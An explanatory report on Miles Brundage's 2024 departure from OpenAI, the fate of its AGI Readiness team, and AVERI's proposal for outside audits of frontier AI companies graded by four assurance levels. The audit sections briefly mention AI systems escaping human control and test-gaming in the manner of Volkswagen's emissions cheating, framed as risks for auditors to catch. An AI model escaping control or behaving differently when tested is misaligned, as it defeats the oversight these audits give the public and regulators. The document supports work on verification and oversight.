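# Miles Brundage's departure from OpenAI and the founding of AVERI

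## Why Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, and what happened to the AGI Readiness team

Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in October 2024 after more than six years there. His last title was Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", a definition quoted in *End of an Era*, Obsolete's account of the departure. OpenAI dissolved Brundage's team as he left. He then spent about a year on independent policy work and co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US nonprofit that launched on 15 January 2026 to research and promote outside audits of the leading AI companies. Brundage had already argued for such audits in 2020 as an OpenAI employee, and leaving let him argue for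 them as an outsider.

### Six years at OpenAI

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it added a for-profit arm in 2019. Brundage recalled in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that he stayed up all night after the 2015 announcement writing about what it might mean. He earned a doctorate in the human and social dimensions of science and technology at Arizona State University, held a postdoctoral position at Oxford and worked at the US Department of Energy. He started at OpenAI as a research scientist on the Policy team and rose to Head of Policy Research. As Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, he advised the company's executives and board.

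He led two teams in that time, Policy Research and then AGI Readiness. By his own account, they did much to shape how OpenAI releases its models. They started its external red teaming programme, in which people outside the company attack a model to find its flaws, and led the work on the first several system cards, which OpenAI publishes alongside its models to describe their testing and known risks. They also published research on the social effects of language models, on AI agents, on regulation and on compute governance, the use of control over computer chips to influence AI development.

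### The 2020 paper on verifiable claims

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) set out the problem that AVERI now works on. The report grew out of a workshop in San Francisco the year before and had 59 authors, from OpenAI, Google, universities and think tanks. More than 80 AI organisations had by then published ethical principles, but such principles are not binding, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company follows its own. The report pointed out that airline passengers rely on the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that surround airline safety, and little on the manufacturer's publicity.

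The paper argued that AI lacked verifiable claims, which it defined as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can judge by evidence and argument. A company's promise to act in society's interests is too vague to check, but an inspector could test a promise to follow a written protocol for handling data. The paper made ten recommendations for widening the range of claims that outsiders could check. Some concerned software and hardware, and four concerned institutions, namely third-party auditing, red teaming, bounties for people who report bias or safety flaws, and sharing information about AI incidents.

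Auditing came first on the list. Developers have good reasons to keep some things private, such as trade secrets, personal data and systems that others could misuse, but they can also use those reasons to avoid scrutiny. An independent auditor with privileged and secured access can examine the private material and report a conclusion without releasing it. The auditor could check what a company says about itself, or compare its conduct with an independent standard.

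"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" recommended that a coalition create a task force to research how to conduct and fund audits of AI systems. The paper acknowledged that there were no established auditing techniques, and that it was unclear who would pay for audits or whether licensing auditors was feasible in so varied a field. It outlined four possible arrangements, ranging from a body with government-backed power to impose sanctions to internal audits with published results, but did not choose among them. It also said that private auditing should complement government regulation, not replace it.

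Brundage and his colleagues' argument about competition gives auditing a purpose beyond consumer protection. A developer that wants to take its time over safety, but cannot check whether its rivals are doing the same, has reason to fear that they are cutting corners and to do so itself. They warned that this could start or worsen a "race to the bottom", and compared it to arms control, where states that suspect others of secretly building a banned weapon have a motive to build it too. Claims that rivals can verify would give developers less reason to cut corners. They did not think verification was sufficient, because some important claims cannot be verified at all, and governments and standards bodies still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

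Brundage repeated the argument in the October 2024 post explaining his resignation. He wrote that companies cut corners partly because they assume others will and cannot tell what is true. He wanted to work out how a company could credibly demonstrate safety while protecting valuable or dangerous intellectual property, which is nearly how the auditor's problem was described in 2020.

### The departure post

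Brundage announced his decision to leave OpenAI on Wednesday 23 October 2024 and left that Friday. He gave three reasons for wanting to influence AI from outside the industry, and said they were hard to rank.

Brundage left partly because he had no time at OpenAI for several research topics he thought important. He also found it hard to publish on everything he cared about, because OpenAI had become so prominent and so many people reviewed its output from so many angles. He thought it reasonable for a company to set some limits on publishing, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, though he had not always agreed with its stance. But the constraints had "become too much" for him.

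He also wanted to be less biased. It is difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working with its people every day, and he was sure that some bias had affected his analysis despite his efforts. Even an unbiased insider has a credibility problem, because the public is right to question policy ideas from people with a financial stake. This troubled him most with his view that AI capabilities were improving fast enough to demand urgent action from governments, which people often dismiss as hype when it comes from industry.

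The last reason was that he had done much of what he came to do. His job had led him to think about how ready OpenAI and the world were to manage increasingly powerful AI systems, which for the world included regulating OpenAI. He had already told OpenAI's executives and board a fair amount about the gaps in the company's readiness and how to address them, and he thought he could do more for the world's readiness from outside.

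In the post's most quoted line, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and he added that the world was not ready either. A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI. By "ready for AGI", he meant ready to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. He referred to increasingly capable AI because he thought the term "AGI" suggests a single threshold when there are really degrees of capability.

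Brundage immediately qualified the verdict by distinguishing whether a company is ready today from whether it is on track to be ready when the time comes. He wrote that the second question depends on how safety and security culture develops, how regulation changes companies' incentives, and how hard safety turns out to be, but he did not answer it. He did say that the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career. He also doubted that OpenAI's leadership would find the verdict controversial, which makes it less of an accusation than it looks in isolation. It was still a striking statement from the person in charge of readiness at a company trying to build AGI.

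### What became of the team

OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. The team's Economic Research group, led by Pamela Mishkin, moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. OpenAI distributed the remaining staff among other teams, and Brundage worked with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a team Achiam was building. Brundage did not say publicly which projects moved there or where individual staff went.

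Rosie Campbell, who had joined OpenAI in mid-2021 and later moved to Policy Research, worked closely with Brundage on governance and AGI readiness, including tests for dangerous capabilities and rules for AI agents. Campbell left some weeks after Brundage, telling colleagues that the mission now seemed easier to pursue from outside, given his departure and the end of the team. Campbell was grateful that OpenAI had supported such unusual policy research, but could not see where in the company to continue it and was unsettled by some of the previous year's changes. This is one person's experience, but it is evidence against the idea that the team's work simply continued under a new structure.

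The Mission Alignment team did not last long either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced Achiam as its leader on 25 September 2024, a month before Brundage left. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, moved its seven employees to other teams and given Achiam the title of chief futurist. OpenAI confirmed the reassignments to TechCrunch (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*).

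How much that mattered depends on what the seven did next. OpenAI said they continued with similar alignment work. In *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) repeated this but described Achiam's new post as a title without real power and said he no longer had a say over products before release. 吕 names no source for that claim, so it deserves some caution.

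Achiam announced his resignation on 8 July 2026, after about nine years at OpenAI and less than six months as chief futurist. *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职* (秦, 2026) gave his last day as 24 July. Achiam cited no particular grievance. He said he had long been thinking about leaving and that people could now work for the mission outside a frontier lab, which is close to what Brundage had said in 2024. In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed him among recent departures, alongside Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. Greg Brockman, the co-founder who was rebuilding the company's leadership before an expected stock market listing, presented the wider executive changes as a shift in corporate focus.

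Within two years of Brundage's exit, OpenAI had dissolved both his team and the team that took over some of its projects, and the leaders of both had left. The public record does not show whether the projects continued elsewhere in the company.

### Was the departure a protest?

OpenAI had lost a safety team much more publicly five months before Brundage resigned. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike jointly led Superalignment, which was trying to work out how to make superintelligent systems safe. Both resigned in the same week of May 2024, and OpenAI folded the team into its broader research. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that Leike had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities until they reached "a breaking point", and that he thought safety culture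 had lost out to products. By August, about half of OpenAI's safety staff had left within a few months.

Obsolete, understandably, interpreted the October departure the same way. OpenAI was reportedly trying to restructure as a for-profit public benefit corporation, a condition of keeping the $6.6 billion it had just raised. Brundage had written in 2019 that OpenAI's first for-profit arm worried him because the nonprofit status was part of what had attracted him, though he had since come round to the arrangement. His remark that he had already given his advice also drew suspicion. Obsolete quoted a commenter on X who reasoned that Brundage would surely have more advice in future, so if he had finished giving it to OpenAI's executives, they were probably not listening.

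These are inferences from timing and tone, with limited support in the post. Brundage does not mention the restructuring there. He calls OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work, welcomes its growing investment in safety culture and tells readers that in most cases they should take a job there. Unlike Leike, he states no disagreement over priorities. The ordinary explanation for the finished advice is that, after setting out the gaps to a small audience, he may reasonably have thought the next year was better spent on a larger one.

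Obsolete also suggested an explanation for the post's friendly tone. A safety researcher who leaves unhappy can put pressure on the company by saying so, but this also discourages other careful people from joining. If the company's culture can still change, the researcher might stay polite to avoid losing those people. Brundage did write that culture matters especially at frontier companies, because regulation leaves so many decisions to the people who work there. But he would have written much the same post whether he was content or just being tactful, so its politeness is weak evidence either way. It is weaker still because Altman was among the people who commented on earlier drafts.

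The farewell message to staff, which Obsolete reprinted in full, is slightly more critical. Brundage told his colleagues that OpenAI had limited time to improve its culture and processes, and that it would not make the right decisions if they gave in to groupthink. He wrote that they had an obligation to speak up, and that the consequences of doing so were usually milder than people assumed. This advice suggests that he saw problems insiders could still fix, and that he did not think the leadership had stopped listening altogether.

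*OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, Fortune, 2024) offered a more mundane explanation. Brundage's job had narrowed over the years as OpenAI hired senior policy figures such as Anna Makanju and Chris Lehane, who took over some of his near-term policy research. This is known in Silicon Valley as "getting layered". Meyer suggested that losing the economics group to Chatterji might have finally prompted Brundage to leave. Brundage did not immediately respond to Fortune's questions. He wrote in his post that the group had belonged to AGI Readiness "until recently", which fits a change shortly before he resigned but does not show that the change caused his resignation.

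Brundage's best-supported grievance is the one he stated himself, about publishing, but the press went further than he did. Meyer reported him as saying that OpenAI placed increasingly restrictive limits on his research, while his post attributes much of the difficulty to the company's prominence. Fortune and Obsolete both recalled that Altman had earlier objected to a paper co-written by Helen Toner, then a board member, who had also co-written the 2020 report, because the paper implicitly criticised OpenAI. That episode makes it more plausible that Brundage felt constrained, though nothing public connects it to his own papers. The available evidence suggests that he left because he wanted independence, and he was worried about safety at every frontier company, including OpenAI.

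An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that independent research would let Brundage have a wider impact, and that the company was "excited to learn from his work". OpenAI also offered to support his next project with funding, early access to its models, and free use of them through their programming interface (API credits). According to Brundage, OpenAI assured him that it would not ask in return to review his work before publication.

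Brundage appreciated OpenAI's offer of money and access but did not accept it immediately. The support would let a new organisation do research that it could not otherwise do, but taking it from OpenAI might compromise the organisation's independence, or at least the appearance of it. AVERI's funding rules later had to address this problem. Brundage wanted to make the decision with future colleagues, whom he had yet to find. In October 2024, he planned to start or join a nonprofit. He had six broad research interests and openly asked for help, since he had never founded an organisation before.

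## Independent policy work and the choice of auditing, late 2024 to 2025

### Six research interests

Brundage left OpenAI with six research topics in mind. He wrote in October 2024 that after a few months of exploring he might focus on just one or two.

The first was assessing and forecasting AI progress. He had once told effective altruists that forecasting wasn't necessarily the best use of their time, because many good policies don't depend on exactly when a capability arrives. He changed his mind after concluding that most policymakers won't act unless they think a problem is urgent. The second was the regulation of frontier AI. He expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of causing a catastrophe within a few years, which left little time to build new institutions, so he wanted to use existing legal powers and influence how the EU implemented its AI Act.

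He was also interested in the economic effects of AI, including how a "robot tax" would compare with a tax on computing power. Another interest was speeding up beneficial uses of AI, partly because shared benefits might give rivals less reason to cut corners. His fifth topic was compute governance. Chips are easier to track than software or talent, but the US office that oversees their export was badly understaffed. The last was "AI grand strategy", or how humanity should handle the technology overall. One problem is that spreading AI development across many organisations prevents a concentration of power but also spreads safety experts thinly. Brundage conceded that research on grand strategy might prove vacuous.

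Auditing came up under regulation, rather than as one of the six topics itself, when Brundage asked how a company can demonstrate safety while protecting its secrets. He compared this to arms control, where countries struggle to prove they are complying with an agreement without revealing sensitive information. He thought the same difficulty was central to domestic AI regulation.

### A "CERN for AI"

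His first big proposal was much more ambitious than auditing. Within three months of leaving OpenAI, Brundage argued in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries fund and manage together. Companies and countries would pool their resources in a civilian project, which would eventually become the world's leading AI developer. They would start by building chips and data centres secure enough to keep even sophisticated states from stealing model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Next they would agree on a plan for keeping AI safe well beyond human levels of intelligence. They would build such systems only after completing both steps, and would distribute the benefits around the world.

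Brundage gave two practical reasons for this. The best safety and security engineers each help only one company, which may not be the one with the most capable models. A project far ahead of its competitors could also slow down for safety, which is hard for companies that are closely matched.

Brundage was not sure that a CERN for AI was the right plan. He thought the main obstacle was that nobody had worked out in enough detail why companies and governments would join. This still looks like the best objection, since the companies with the most to contribute also have the most to lose by merging. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls instead for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. In June 2025 Brundage wrote that the situation in Iran showed why an "IAEA for AI" could not by itself prevent international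 crises over AI. The CERN idea did have some supporters, and *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the European think tank CFG, thanks him for his input.

The Berkeley post also contains an early hint of AVERI. Brundage mentioned that he was thinking of starting an organisation to develop plans like this one and work on a few related problems, such as the need for sceptical third parties to verify that an AI system is safe without making it less secure.

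### "Time's Up for AI Policy" and the bet with Gary Marcus

OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, on 20 December 2024. The same day, Brundage wrote in *Time's Up for AI Policy* that companies were almost certain to build and deploy AI that exceeds humans in nearly every cognitive domain within a few years. He cited public evidence that companies had made rapid progress by training larger neural networks on more data and then rewarding them for solving problems, and he saw no sign of this progress running out. Companies were also about to scale up the reward-based training, build much bigger data centres and automate more of their own research. He wanted comprehensive AI regulation in the US, many more government AI experts with security clearances, better safety practices at companies and progress in international talks on military AI, all by the end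 of 2025.

Brundage admitted that the argument was not airtight. Its weakest part is his appeal to what AI company leaders say, since he could only ask readers to "please, please trust me" that it wasn't hype. The request was odd, given that he had left OpenAI partly because the public had reason to doubt such assurances.

Governments also find it hard to act on a forecast they cannot check. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, raised a related problem in *Import AI 410*, calling AI policy "very difficult" for people who believe that badly managed AI could literally end the world. Congress did not pass comprehensive legislation by Brundage's deadline.

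Ten days after the post, he put money on his forecast. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out a bet between Brundage and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it
- do the same for a new novel
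- write engaging biographies and obituaries without making things up
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that software can check.

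If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Both men also pledged to donate their own stakes whatever happens, so the winner mainly gains the right to choose where the money goes. In an ordinary wager at these odds, Brundage's side would appeal only to someone more than about 91% sure of winning.

Marcus and Brundage agreed to appoint a panel of judges with broad discretion. The judges can count a task as done even if nobody has built a system for it, as long as it is feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Ten separate systems would not count. Brundage can miss only two tasks, so he needs AI to manage at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks. Whether a screenplay is "Oscar-calibre" is a matter of taste, so the result may depend on the judges as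 much as on the technology.

At one point, 54 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning in the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. As of December 2026, the bet has about a year left, and the judges may take some months after that to decide.

### China, and a shorter list

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable reasoning model that anyone could download. In *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, Brundage described the release as the continuation of a trend, though many American commentators saw it as a shock. At OpenAI he had watched competitors match each advance, usually within months and always within a few years, often at much lower cost because they could build on published research. He concluded that the US had no secret technique to protect and would not have a monopoly on superhuman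 AI. He argued that it should keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China, while working with China on testing for dangerous capabilities, on keeping AI under human control and on military rules that each side could eventually verify.

A short lead might still be decisive if AI starts to speed up its own development. Brundage accepted that this could give the US dramatically better models, but he thought even second place would bring China great military and economic power. There is also some tension between cutting a country off from chips and asking for its help with safety.

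His reasoning about R1 also makes the CERN plan less plausible. The plan needed one project to stay far ahead, which is difficult if rivals catch up in months, although Brundage had hoped that the project's control of computing power would help. If several competitors remain, they need a way to check each other's claims. Brundage returned to the subject in an April article on balancing competition and cooperation, written with Grace Werner, later a colleague at AVERI.

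The clearest sign that Brundage was narrowing his work came on 15 February 2025, when he published *Some Very Important Things (That I Won't Be Working On This Year)*. He listed five subjects that he was leaving mostly to others because he thought his skills suited other problems better. One was the economic effects of AI, which had been among the original six topics, although he was confident that AI would eliminate many millions of jobs within a few years. Another was making people feel how fast AI was advancing, which had been an important part of the first topic and the whole purpose of "Time's Up". The other three were rules and infrastructure for AI agents, public understanding of how to use AI, and a possible compromise between the US and the EU over the AI Act, though he still planned to write about the Act from time to time. He did not say in the post what he had chosen instead.

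### The dispute over GPT-2

In March 2025 Brundage publicly accused OpenAI of rewriting its own history. The company had published a statement of its approach to safety that discussed GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019 but whose full version it at first withheld for fear of misuse. OpenAI now attributed that caution to its earlier belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap, and that the only way to practise for its arrival was to treat existing systems as more dangerous than they looked. It now expected gradual progress, in which it could release each model and learn from how people used it.

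Brundage had been closely involved in the GPT-2 release. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reported his reply that none of the caution was based on expecting a sudden leap. OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned each time, so he thought the launch was entirely consistent with the company's current approach. He praised most of the new statement but feared that this passage would put the burden of proof on anyone with a safety concern and require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to stop a release. He called that "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

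OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, and Brundage declined to add anything. Nolan quotes the passage in slightly different words than Zvi Mowshowitz does in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, which suggests that OpenAI edited it. Both versions link GPT-2 to the sudden-leap view.

Brundage is a good witness on why OpenAI was cautious, though he was defending a decision he had helped make. Whether the caution was necessary is a separate question. Many academics thought at the time that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and the feared misuse did not happen. Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, granted this but argued that nobody could have known it in advance, and that a staged release lets a company find out while it can still withdraw the model. His argument seems right, and it supports Brundage on the burden of proof, whatever OpenAI's motives were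 in 2019.

### From securing models to auditing companies

In his next post, *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (11 March), Brundage addressed a practical problem that any auditor would face. He argued against people who think that AI companies cannot protect their systems from determined states, or cannot do so without unacceptable sacrifices. He explained at length their view that the leading companies were only months apart, so none could accept security measures that halved its pace or drove its researchers to a competitor. They thought requiring a security clearance for everyone was unworkable because so many important staff were not US citizens. They also argued that departing staff take ideas with them and that a rival can train its own model on another's outputs.

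He conceded much of this and proposed to concentrate on securing the weights. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a few terabytes, and almost nobody needs direct access to it, including the company's own researchers. A data centre could let questions and answers through while limiting how much other data gets out. Brundage pointed out that the world already protects nuclear weapons and the cryptographic keys behind online commerce. RAND, a US research organisation, had also studied how to secure weights and called for large investments to begin immediately. But he acknowledged that the necessary chip features did not yet work for models of commercial size, so he had shown that the goal was plausible but not that anyone could reach it soon. Securing the weights matters for auditing because a company has less to fear from outsiders who can examine a model but cannot take it.

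Later that month Brundage debated Dean Ball, a policy writer who went on to advise AVERI, about Ball's plan for private governance of AI. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht liked Ball's idea of letting market forces shape the safeguards, but saw limits to it for the most transformative systems and where national security takes precedence. Brundage left the discussion unresolved in *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal* and was not sure that he endorsed all of his own comments.

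In May, Brundage wrote that policymakers should pay more attention to a company's overall safety and security practices and less to the properties of individual AI systems. This became one of AVERI's main ideas. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the same shift in focus on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare.

In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, published on 19 June 2025, Brundage argued that governing frontier AI requires agreement on what is safe and secure enough, incentives for companies to comply, and evidence that they are complying. His preferred incentive was a federal law with fines, but he also wanted pressure from insurers, investors and large customers, so that the system would not depend on government alone.

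He described three sources of evidence. Companies can publish information, though some is too sensitive to release. Outsiders can assess the companies, with anything from a shallow test of a public product to a full "AI audit" of training data, internal documents and other non-public material. Legal protection for whistleblowers also helps, because if staff can safely report serious violations, the absence of reports is mildly reassuring.

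Audits depend on the other two parts of the scheme, because an auditor has little to measure a company against without detailed standards, and a company with no incentive to cooperate can refuse to let the auditor in. Brundage acknowledged that AI standards were far less developed than those for food or aircraft, and that outsiders still had to negotiate for enough access to reach informed conclusions.

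### Founding the nonprofit

Brundage co-founded AVERI in 2025 but still appeared in public as an individual for at least the first half of the year. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, lists him without an affiliation among the reviewers of its March draft. In June, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, introduced him as an independent researcher in *AI, Cybersecurity, and Securing Model Weights with Miles Brundage and Chris Rohlf*.

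Brundage later gave the fullest explanation of the choice in *The Launch of AVERI*. He traced the idea to several themes in his earlier work, including the need for competitors to trust that they are all following the same standards. He cited the 2020 paper on verifiable claims as an early clue. He also thought that people who disagreed about almost everything else in AI could agree on audits. That made auditing a more practical project than a CERN for AI, which would have required rival companies and governments to merge their efforts.

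Brundage named Halcyon Futures first among AVERI's funders but did not give the size or date of its grant. He also did not give the month of founding or say which of his colleagues were co-founders. He said that AVERI had "already pivoted several times" before its launch, as other nonprofits and companies started and dropped projects in the same field, and that he expected to change course again. He did not describe the abandoned plans.

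## The launch of AVERI in January 2026 and its proposal for audits

AVERI's goal is to make outside audits of frontier AI companies effective and universal. It is a think tank and does not want to become an audit firm. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that Brundage expected existing accounting and testing firms, or new startups, to do most of the auditing. AVERI did plan some pilot audits, which Brundage wrote were meant to go "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100", meaning to show that such audits are possible and leave others to repeat them.

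### People, money and independence

Brundage is AVERI's executive director and sits on its board with Max Henderson and Mike McCormick. At launch he named six colleagues: Sean McGregor, Carly Tryens, George Balston, Grace Werner, A. Feder Cooper and Stone Addington. The advisers were Dean Ball, David Duvenaud, Gillian Hadfield, José Hernández-Orallo and Bri Treece.

AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff (about twice the team Brundage named) and two years of operations. Besides Halcyon Futures, the donors included Fathom, Coefficient Giving, the Good Forever Foundation, Sympatico Ventures, Craig Falls and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator. The AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies also donated. No donor provided a majority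 of the funding.

AVERI accepts API credits from frontier AI developers but no cash, as TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026) reported in the month of the launch. It also takes no cash from the companies' executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab had offered credits by the launch, and Microsoft did so later. The policy settled the question of what support to accept, which OpenAI's 2024 offer had raised for Brundage.

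The rule removes the most obvious conflict of interest, because the companies give AVERI no grants that they could threaten to withdraw. But credits are worth money too, and AVERI needs the companies' cooperation for its pilots. AVERI could lose one supplier of credits and carry on, since it has several competing suppliers. That competition helps less with access, because anyone who wants to look inside Google, for example, needs Google's permission.

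The employees' gifts are harder to judge. Brundage told Fortune that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and would love to see more accountability, but many people who work in frontier AI also own shares in the companies, and he did not say how much these donors gave. The insurer's interest is clearer. It writes safety standards for AI, and Brundage said it supported AVERI because audits could check whether companies comply with them. Two of its staff co-wrote AVERI's launch paper, which suggests that insurers would be well placed to hire auditors but does not recommend any particular way of paying for audits. Treece, one of the advisers, works at Fathom, another donor.

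None of this shows that donors shaped AVERI's conclusions. The arrangements seem good enough for a think tank, whose arguments anyone can read and dispute. They would be less adequate for an auditor, whose readers have to trust conclusions drawn from evidence they can't see. The pilots move AVERI somewhat closer to being an auditor.

### The case for outside audits

AVERI published its proposal on the day it launched. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, combined with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep, secure access to non-public information. Verification means confirming a specific fact, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. The proposal covers companies that build frontier AI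 and keep the weights private, not businesses that only use other companies' models.

The paper has 48 authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and staff of several organisations that test AI models. According to a note on the first page, authorship implies endorsement of every claim only in Brundage's case, and it does not commit anyone's employer. The list therefore shows broad interest in auditing, but not that all 48 agree on the details.

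Their main argument is that AI companies have conflicting incentives. A company racing to release a model must also decide whether the model is too dangerous to release, and its safety staff may come under pressure to approve it in time. Outsiders have less reason to give in and may notice things that a close-knit team has stopped questioning. There is some evidence that outside scrutiny works. Government institutes in Britain and the US found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them. An auditor who sees several companies can also spread good practice among them.

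Customers would benefit too, because a hospital or a small business can't investigate a frontier model itself. Publishing more information would only partly help, because even details that are safe to release can take an expert to interpret.

Brundage called auditing a "no-brainer" regardless of whether AI is a normal technology or an unusually dangerous one. Electricity and the internet both gave rise to industries that manage their risks, and nobody had to believe that electricity was an existential threat for this to happen. This is a good argument for audits, but it doesn't settle how thorough they should be. Someone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology may be content with a few weeks of testing, while someone who expects superhuman systems soon will want much more.

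Brundage and his co-authors prefer private auditors under public oversight. They doubt that most governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they would rather not concentrate power over AI in one institution. They acknowledge that private auditing has failed badly elsewhere, including at the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard. But they also cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning against letting manufacturers certify themselves.

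Existing practice fell well short of the proposal. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and those with greater access usually worked under confidential contracts. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI.

### Four kinds of risk, and the whole company

An audit would cover four categories of risk. The first is intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. The second is unintended behaviour, which ranges from deleting a user's files to escaping human control. The third is information security, which covers the theft of model weights or customer data and sabotage of the systems themselves. The fourth is "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm.

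The paper compares these categories with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents, and reports that they covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. This is a useful check, though a record of past incidents can't show whether the categories cover dangers that have yet to occur. The paper deliberately leaves out slower social changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, which are hard to trace to one company's decisions.

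The paper's most distinctive recommendation is to audit the company as a whole. It warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor reaches a correct conclusion about one part and wrongly applies it to everything. For example, a company may have a well-behaved public chatbot and a riskier internal model that nobody outside has tested. It may also change a filter or give a model a new tool after the audit, so the audited system is no longer the one in use. Components that are safe separately can also become dangerous in combination, as when software lets a model carry out a long series of actions.

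Security is the clearest example of why auditors would need to examine a company's computing hardware and how it makes decisions, as well as its models. A company can protect its public interface very well while leaving its model weights exposed on an internal server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the company's safeguards, so even an accurate, favorable report on the public product would be nearly useless. At least two frontier AI companies have already lost research secrets to theft.

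### The four assurance levels

No auditor can examine everything, so Brundage and his co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence a conclusion deserves. Access increases at each level, and the auditor takes less on trust. They gave these rough estimates in January 2026, with "very high uncertainty" about the costs:

| Level | Duration | Cost | Feasible when? |
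|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with major investment soon |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with major investment soon |

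If a company claims that its best model's weights are safe from theft, what an auditor could say about that claim changes considerably from one level to the next.

**AAL-1** is an audit of one system. The auditor can query several versions of the model through its programming interface, see its written reasoning and switch some safety filters off. The company also provides an organisation chart, an overview of its safeguards and written statements, which the auditor takes largely at face value. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, or a glaring gap between a policy and the supporting documents, but not to detect concealment. Querying a model gives almost no evidence about whether someone could steal it, so on weight security the auditor could only read the policy, ask who is responsible and report no obvious defect, still relying mostly on the company's word.

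At **AAL-2**, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They get partial access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of past incidents and interviews with staff in several departments. They repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one the public uses. They can discover negligence, selective reporting and basic security failures, but they assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. To check the security of the model's weights, for example, they could question the security team and test whether the controls at a chosen data centre match the policy, but they might miss a copy that the company had sent to a customer's data centre.

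**AAL-3** gives auditors full access to the models and authority to examine any system, process or decision. They stay for years, use automated monitoring and follow internal communications about safety. They should catch most concealment if the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent. They would directly verify all the important protections for the model weights and find out when something changed. They could still be wrong if a supplier had tampered with the hardware or several parties had conspired to deceive them.

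**AAL-4** is for readers who assume the company will cheat. Rozenshtein and Brundage discussed this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software detected emissions tests and cut emissions only during them. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, take apart samples of hardware and check logs that nobody can secretly alter. Whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting a theft. Governments would probably have to take part. Conclusions at this level should be strong enough for a treaty between the US and China, and the remaining doubts would concern unknown methods of evasion or undiscovered flaws in well-studied cryptography.

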